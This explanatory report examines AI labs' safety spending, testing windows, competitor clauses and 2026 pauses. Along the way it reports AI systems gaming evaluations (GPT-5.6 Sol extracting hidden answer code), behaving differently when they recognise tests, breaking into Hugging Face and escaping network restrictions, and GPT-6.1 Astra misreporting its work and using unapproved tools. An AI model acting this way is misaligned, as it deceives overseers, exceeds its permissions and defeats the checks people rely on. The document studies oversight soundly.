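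### What a checkable pledge would specify

A lab could avoid most of this confusion with a promise such as, "In every quarter until the end of 2030, at least 5 percent of the work done on our chips will be for alignment research." In the example above, this promise would provide 200 units over four years, ten times as much as the 5-percent reading, even though it sounds less generous than OpenAI's pledge.

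This version takes the percentage from all the compute the lab uses in the quarter, so the amount promised grows with the company. It measures compute by work done rather than by number of chips, so a lab can't fill the quota with its slowest machines. A fixed amount of compute would also be a legitimate base if the lab said how large it was and whether it included chips on order. Readers need the same information to interpret OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10 percent of its compute in 2026.

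If a promise is measured only after four years, a shortfall can go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. Quarterly targets would reveal it sooner. But research needs more compute in some quarters than in others, and a rigid quota might push a team to run pointless experiments. Letting the team carry unused compute forward for a quarter or two would mostly solve this, provided that only the researchers could decide to leave it unused.

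To make clear what the compute is for, a pledge needs a written list of the work that counts. For alignment, the list would probably include experiments on supervising stronger models, understanding how models work internally and detecting deception, but exclude filters that run on customers' conversations. If a training run served both alignment and another purpose, the lab could count only the extra compute that alignment required. Some cases would still be disputable, but publishing the list would at least keep the lab from widening its definition of "safety" after making the promise.

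A promised share of compute is useful only if the researchers have priority in using it. If a product team can interrupt their jobs whenever it needs chips, the researchers may get their 5 percent mostly at night and never finish a large experiment. The lab should therefore reserve some capacity for them, including a fair part of its newest hardware, and say who can override the reservation. At OpenAI, the team reportedly had to ask for extra chips from executives who also oversaw the company's other research and products, and had little recourse when those executives refused.

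An auditor would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and permission to inspect a sample of jobs to check that they were labeled accurately. Large computing clusters already log much of this. The auditor could publish the percentage without the total, so that rivals don't learn how much compute the lab has. The auditor should also publish how much compute the alignment researchers requested and how much of that the lab refused.

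## How long models are tested before release

Testing time should be easier for outsiders to check than compute, because release dates are public and outside testers sometimes publish the date they received a model. The wait between those dates also delays the lab's income from the model.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Eight people familiar with the work said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the week after the report. One person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two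 months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

There were also complaints about which versions of the models were tested. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to find out how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. Testers also worked on checkpoints, versions saved before a model is finished. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

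OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody had set a standard for how much fine-tuning a lab should do.

OpenAI's testers squeezed their safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. The model was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people said that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had already invited employees to the launch party. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

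A member of the Preparedness team gave a milder account, saying the week was long enough to finish the tests, though the timing was tight. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Afterwards, he said, they told themselves, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

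OpenAI deserves credit for the fallback plan, because managers have less reason to dismiss a bad test result if they can launch something on schedule either way. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features for further safety work. But it was apparently more willing to spend money on evaluators than to delay the launch.

### A late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google published the card 22 days after the release, according to TIME. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager".

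On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers but didn't name them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers had signed an open letter about the delay. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. The institute reportedly had no access before the release, which is consistent with Google's statement if the institute tested the model afterwards.

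A late model card is weak evidence that the tests were short. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for months and then been slow to write up the results. But people could use the model for three weeks before outsiders could read any of the test results. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks late.

### What outside testers had

Statements from outside testers are better evidence because they often include dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these statements for releases up to April 2026. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. It also covers only models for which someone published a duration, and these may not be typical.

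The table also includes several models described in other published statements. METR is a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological risks. The UK and US institutes are government bodies. Dashes mark missing details.

| Model and release | Tester | Access or testing began | Days to release | Version tested | Length of work and limits |
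|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began August 2022 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | — | — | February 2024 checkpoint | "A number of weeks"; no view inside the model |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | Early March | About 70 | Several snapshots | Individual access times unknown |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August | 15 | — | 12 days |
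| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 9 | — | 6 days |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | UK and US institutes | — | — | — | "Limited period" |
| o1, December 2024 | UK and US institutes | — | — | Pre-release version | Partial, preliminary results |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before release | 7 | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | — | — | — | Mostly one week |
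| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Unnamed groups | — | — | — | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | — | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | 28 | Checkpoint | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | 22 September | 7 | Early snapshot | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November | — | Checkpoint | Two weeks |
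| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 13 November | 11 | — | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | 24 January | 12 | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | — | — | — | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | — | Two checkpoints | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint | No robust measurement |
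| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI may not have run safety tests on GPT-5.4 Pro, in addition to not publishing any results. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that the model should have had its own safety results because OpenAI sold it as a separate and much more expensive model.

Since September 2024, testing windows with known start and end dates have ranged from 7 to 28 days, with a median of 11 and no clear trend. Outside testers of OpenAI's models had one or two weeks well before the Financial Times published its story, and testers of other labs' models have often had about as long since then.

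The long early testing periods aren't quite comparable. GPT-4's seven months are counted from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and nobody has published how long each expert had the model. The experts who tested GPT-4o had about ten weeks before its release and continued until late June, while the tests for catastrophic risk took one week, so ten weeks and one week are both accurate figures for how long OpenAI spent testing it. METR's 15 days with o3 are also consistent with other testers having less than a week, because OpenAI may have given testers different amounts of time.

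Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, though it is unclear whether METR had access for that whole period. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of the code's 20 days.

Comments on testers' access are at least as informative as the dates. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given the testers of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two government institutes, warned against treating their results on o1 as a judgement that the model was safe to release. An updated version of o1 might also have behaved differently.

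That last warning points to a conflict between testing for longer and testing the version that will be released. If a lab keeps changing a model until shortly before launch, outside testers can have an early version for weeks or the final one for days. To give them the final version for weeks, the lab would have to stop changing the model weeks before launch.

### When more access isn't enough

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). METR still couldn't measure the model's abilities reliably.

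METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated in these tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
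| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Repeating the tests wouldn't settle how to count the cheating. METR relied partly on other scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

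METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its note. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore asks readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. METR finds the results somewhat reassuring because OpenAI detected Sol's bad behaviour and told METR about it. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to hide its bad behaviour.

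### Automation and the calendar

OpenAI's claim that automation saves time is plausible. To test GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, and reported about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task would need 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. A few days of automated testing can therefore cover far more cases than months of testing by hand.

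The number of days is a poor measure of testing for other reasons too. A larger team can do more in a week, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer new tests. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, possibly because there was less to learn. Labs also increasingly test models throughout development, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A count that starts when outsiders get the model leaves out this earlier testing.

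But automation speeds up running tests more than it speeds up understanding the results. Suppose a lab cuts its testing window from 60 working days to 6, and automation raises the number of test runs from 50 to 5,000 a day. Before and after the change, 2 percent of the runs look suspicious enough for a person to read, and four analysts each work eight hours a day.

| | Long window | Short window |
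|---|---|---|
| Working days | 60 | 6 |
| Test runs | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Suspicious runs | 60 | 600 |
| Analysts' hours | 1,920 | 192 |
| Time for each suspicious run | 32 hours | 19 minutes |

The lab can truthfully report ten times as many test runs, but its analysts have a hundredth of the time to examine each suspicious one. Hiring 36 more analysts would raise that time from 19 minutes to 3.2 hours. An AI system that correctly dismissed nine tenths of the false alarms would also help, but neither change would leave time for a two-week follow-up experiment.

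Studies with human participants are especially hard to speed up. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and compare how the two groups do. Using a faster model doesn't shorten the time cell cultures take to grow. OpenAI could book evaluators for GPT-4o in advance only because it knew which tests it wanted to run.

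Testers find some dangers only when they have time to explore. GPT-4's testers, for example, found some abilities after two months, although later testers can check for the same abilities on the first day. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects short tests to miss more problems as models work in large groups, take on longer tasks and keep memories. Anthropic has similarly said that in ordinary conversations, a model may refuse a harmful request at first but give in after the user rephrases it several times.

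More runs also don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Repeating such a test would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it thinks it is being watched.

### Did competition shorten the tests?

Insiders at OpenAI mostly said that commercial pressure was rushing safety tests. One person familiar with the o3 tests told the Financial Times that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Others said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said "They're all in a rush", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. William Saunders, an engineer who left the company in February 2024, had complained of "rushed and not very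 solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

The launch dates fit this explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR had about a week to work on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March and o3 in April. But labs were by then releasing major models so often that almost any short window would have fallen near a rival's launch. GPT-5 also fits less well, because it had the longest dated window since GPT-4o, and there is little reason to think competition had eased by August 2025.

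Frequent releases could explain the shorter windows, even without pressure from a particular rival. METR tested four OpenAI releases in 2025, in February, April, August and November. If each test had lasted six months, testers would have been working on two models at once most of the time. That is possible with enough staff, but every model would have reached customers months later. A lab with no competitors would also be less tempted to release models so often, so this explanation still depends partly on competition.

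Poor planning probably mattered too, at least for GPT-4o. The Preparedness team was using a new procedure for the first time, and its representative said OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". Automation must also account for some of the time saved.

Competition probably shortened the tests, since people in different jobs at OpenAI independently described pressure to ship. It is harder to say by how much, because labs don't publish the launch dates they originally planned or whether they brought any forward after a rival's announcement.

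### Since July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since added safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before going to customers. The reviews slow its releases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

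In August OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical, the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. It then ran more tests and announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The release began two days later. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model, and testing at that stage doesn't appear in any count of days before release.

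It is less clear whether outside testers have had more time, because the dates needed to work this out are missing for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's move to longer testing may also have begun before the attack. It described the tests of GPT-5.6 as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", without giving a length, and METR had published its note on that model in June.

Staged releases make testing windows harder to measure. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, that model became available over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The window is shorter if it ends when the first outside user gets access than if it ends when everyone does. Problems can surface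 in the extra weeks, but some customers are already using the model by then.

Outside evaluators' time has increased most clearly in work that isn't tied to a launch. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will look for signs that models have tried to undermine their developers, in training or in internal use, and ask whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

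This fits what METR had already been asking for. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically instead of concentrating on single models. METR later wrote that nobody can tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

The assessors will have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can publish what employees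 tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

annawang's proposal would make testing time much easier to verify. Before using a new model internally for anything except safety tests, a lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Anthropic's 14-day trial restriction on internal use is already close to the lower end. A lab could still waste the time, since a waiting period doesn't guarantee good tests. But the auditor would have a start date for every model covered by the rule, and could check whether the version that testers examined was the one the lab went on to use.

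## What written policies promise when rivals do not pay the same cost

A waiting period before internal use puts a lab at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too. Most large labs publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Several of these policies also contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax its safeguards if rivals don't match them. A policy with such a clause describes what the lab is willing to give up for safety and what its rivals could do to make it stop.

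### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development", which could be very expensive, until it has specified those safeguards.

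If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the clause lets it lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI reasons that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

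Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The line sounds looser on its own than the clause is, because the next sentence of the announcement lists the conditions for an adjustment.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Among other factors, it considers the risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. This is part of the ordinary review, and the clause's conditions don't apply to it. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

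The framework gives no amount of money, staff or compute. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides how much to spend on carrying it out and whether to accept the remaining risk. The advisory group can't block these decisions, but the board can overrule them. The group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which means keeping the cost to the company down.

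OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable. That promise didn't depend on what rivals did, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with commitments that mostly depend on rivals' actions.

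The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI policy, describes another reason. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This was a real flaw, because a lab may avoid finding out whether it must keep a promise if keeping it would be too expensive. Anthropic could also have addressed this by letting an outside body decide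 when a model had crossed a threshold.

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
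| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if either it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The first commitment limits the delay. If Anthropic leads by six months and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant, it has promised to wait about four months at most. The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model behaves in much the same way, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Under the second commitment, what Anthropic must do depends on what its competitors have done.

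None of this requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which may well be the most likely situation. The policy says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, so its practice has not necessarily weakened along with its promise. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to a pause as they could under the old text.

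If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because others would pose the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that is a major reason for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. OpenAI's ordinary review has no equivalent step. Anthropic has also kept some commitments that don't depend on rivals, including its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

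### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made a similar argument a year before Anthropic. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* said that some precautions benefit society much less if only one developer takes them. It therefore recommended them to the whole industry, and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether others did. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind didn't promise to confirm what a rival had done or to stay more protective than that rival.

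Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, judged a model's danger by what it would add to the tools people already have. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would make possible a catastrophe that couldn't happen without it, and if Meta couldn't reduce the danger enough. Meta promised to stop developing any model at that level. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's would add little, and the promise to stop might never apply.

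xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied more on test scores. One requirement was that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. A rival's behaviour has no effect on that score. However, a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass, so the requirement probably wouldn't cost xAI much.

Of these policies, OpenAI's sets the clearest conditions for lowering safeguards, while Anthropic's gives the most detail on when the company will delay. Google DeepMind's text left the company the most room to decide later.

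### Does a lone careful lab achieve anything?

The argument for competitor clauses is that a careful lab loses influence if it is the only one spending on safety, and the world is no safer. An example with invented numbers can test this argument. Labs A and B share a market. A careless lab serving the whole market would create a 10 percent risk of disaster, and a careful one a 2 percent risk. Each lab adds to the total risk in proportion to its share of customers.

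| What the labs do | A's share of customers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careless | 50% | 10% |
| Only A is careful, and it keeps its customers | 50% | 6% |
| Only A is careful, and it loses most of its customers | 10% | 9.2% |
| Both are careful | 50% | 2% |

A's caution reduces the risk in every case, though by less than a point if most of its customers leave. The claim that caution does not improve safety therefore needs a further assumption. Anthropic assumes that a lab that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research.

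Suppose A's research would make both labs' models a fifth safer, but A can afford it only if it keeps up by being careless. Total risk is then 8 percent when both labs are careless. If A is careful and can't do the research, the risk is 10 − 8*s* percent, where *s* is the fraction of customers A has. That risk exceeds 8 percent only if A has less than a quarter of customers. If A has 40 percent, its caution would still reduce the risk to 6.8 percent.

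The argument can therefore hold, but only if a lab would lose many customers and its research is valuable, shared with rivals and impossible to fund any other way. A lab is unlikely to lose half its customers over a delay of a few weeks, although it might over a year's pause. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for limiting delay than for ruling it out.

### Can one exception trigger the next?

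Critics of competitor clauses worry that when one lab invokes its exception, another will follow. Suppose labs A and B both promise safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, and B then releases a model with only 60. If A's policy lets it drop slightly below any careless rival, A can go to 59, then B can go to 58, and so on with no lower limit.

OpenAI's conditions would prevent this if everyone had good information. A would have to keep its safeguards above B's, so it could lower them only to 61. B, with the same clause, would then have no grounds for lowering its own, because A's would still be better. The clause would still have let A's safeguards fall by 19 points.

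Labs keep many of their safeguards secret, so one lab can underestimate another's. Suppose labs A and B both start with safeguards rated at 60 points, and each underestimates the other's by five points and sets its own one point above its estimate. A thinks B is at 55 and drops to 56. B then thinks A is at 51 and drops to 52. Each new level is four points below the last, so after ten moves B is at 20, and each lab sincerely believes it is the more careful one. Each step might also seem too small to "meaningfully" increase risk, even though together the steps remove two thirds of B's original protection.

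Rigorous confirmation is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it may be hard to get. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without that knowledge, it could hardly meet its own test for lowering its safeguards. It also says it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", so it was willing to accept some competitive disadvantage without proof that its rivals would do the same.

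Anthropic's policy works differently in the example. If both labs have highly capable models and neither is careful, neither has to delay. But if A becomes careful and can prove it, B must match A's strong safeguards, because A is its only competitor. With two labs, one can therefore oblige the other to strengthen its safeguards, which is a good argument for acting first. A third, careless lab with an equally capable model would release B from that obligation, because the commitment applies only when *all* such competitors are careful. The policy therefore gives a lot of influence to the least careful lab near the front.

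OpenAI proposes to solve this with common standards that take effect at set levels of capability. It wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has begun publishing its own progress on it. If other labs did the same, Anthropic could also judge more easily whether it had a significant lead. But perplexity measures only capability, so rivals would still need some way to check one another's safeguards.

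### What outside bodies ask for

A rule that binds every lab avoids much of this difficulty. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires management to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing serious risks. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and they must be appropriate to the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

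The code sets no minimum for any of these resources, so a company could sign it and still spend very little if it judged the risk to be low. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The competitor clause is in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, and using it wouldn't release OpenAI from the Act.

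The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the American labs, since Meta signed it along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its main advantage is that direct rivals accepted the same terms on the same day, which weakens the excuse that competitors aren't doing the same safety work.

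The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index found that xAI and Meta had not presented evidence of more than minimal investment in safety research. For xAI, this fits the Washington Post's report of a tiny safety team. But a lab that spent heavily on safety without disclosing it would get the same result.

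The EU code is the most likely of the three to produce comparable figures on staff and compute, because it already names both and applies to several labs. The AI Office would have to ask every signatory for the same numbers, using one definition of safety work, and publish at least the percentages. Testing time would be easier to compare, because the code already has a benchmark of 20 business days. Auditors under the White House Accord could collect the same figures if their instructions covered them. The *AI Safety Index* can put identical questions to every company but cannot make them answer, and the labs refused to give Olson even a headcount.

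The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced the compute figure with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers, and extended the interval to six months. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that the shorter deadline had led to worse tests.

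Both reasons are sensible, but the policy was easier to check when it had numbers. Anthropic admitted at the time that its latest tests had finished three days late. The July 2026 policy makes one official responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources", and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had missed that target, or by how much.

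## Pauses, delays and reassigned staff in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training runs, held back models, and moved staff and computing power to safety work. These were actual decisions, unlike the promises in the labs' safety policies, and some were expensive.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Staff used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs to test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

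OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical.

When OpenAI paused one kind of training, it gave up speed on its most advanced models but probably kept most of its compute in use. It cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent and raised the allocation to other classes by 17.2 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra-class models had been using 22.5 percent of the chips before the cut, the increase elsewhere would have offset all of it. If they had been using 40 percent, total use would have fallen by about 13 percent.

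On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also reported that, the same weekend, the company said its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human work. OpenAI would have had these agents without the August pause, so their work doesn't offset the time lost to it. If anything, the agents increase the amount of research lost in each week of a pause.

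The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and also stopped testing them or running them with tools, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It was the first such escape since OpenAI took preventive measures. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI gave no end date, so the cost of the pause can't be reliably estimated.

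OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Altman said the company already prepares safety cases before certain runs that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. He acknowledged that safeguards have significant costs and said "pacing will be well worth this cost", but gave no amount.

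### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length.

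This is the clearest example of an alignment cost among the things either lab gave up in these months. The model failed tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and OpenAI gave up its release. In Leike's terms, this is a time-to-deployment tax.

The cancellation was a limited loss for OpenAI. It hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, in which case the pretraining would not be wasted. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so OpenAI went without an improved model for two months at most.

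OpenAI might also have made the same decision without caring much about safety. Altman told CNBC that cancelling the model was part of the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users. That is believable, since a company that lets an AI agent work on its software doesn't want one that misreports its work and tries to use services nobody approved. If customers would have rejected the model, the cancellation is little evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety alone.

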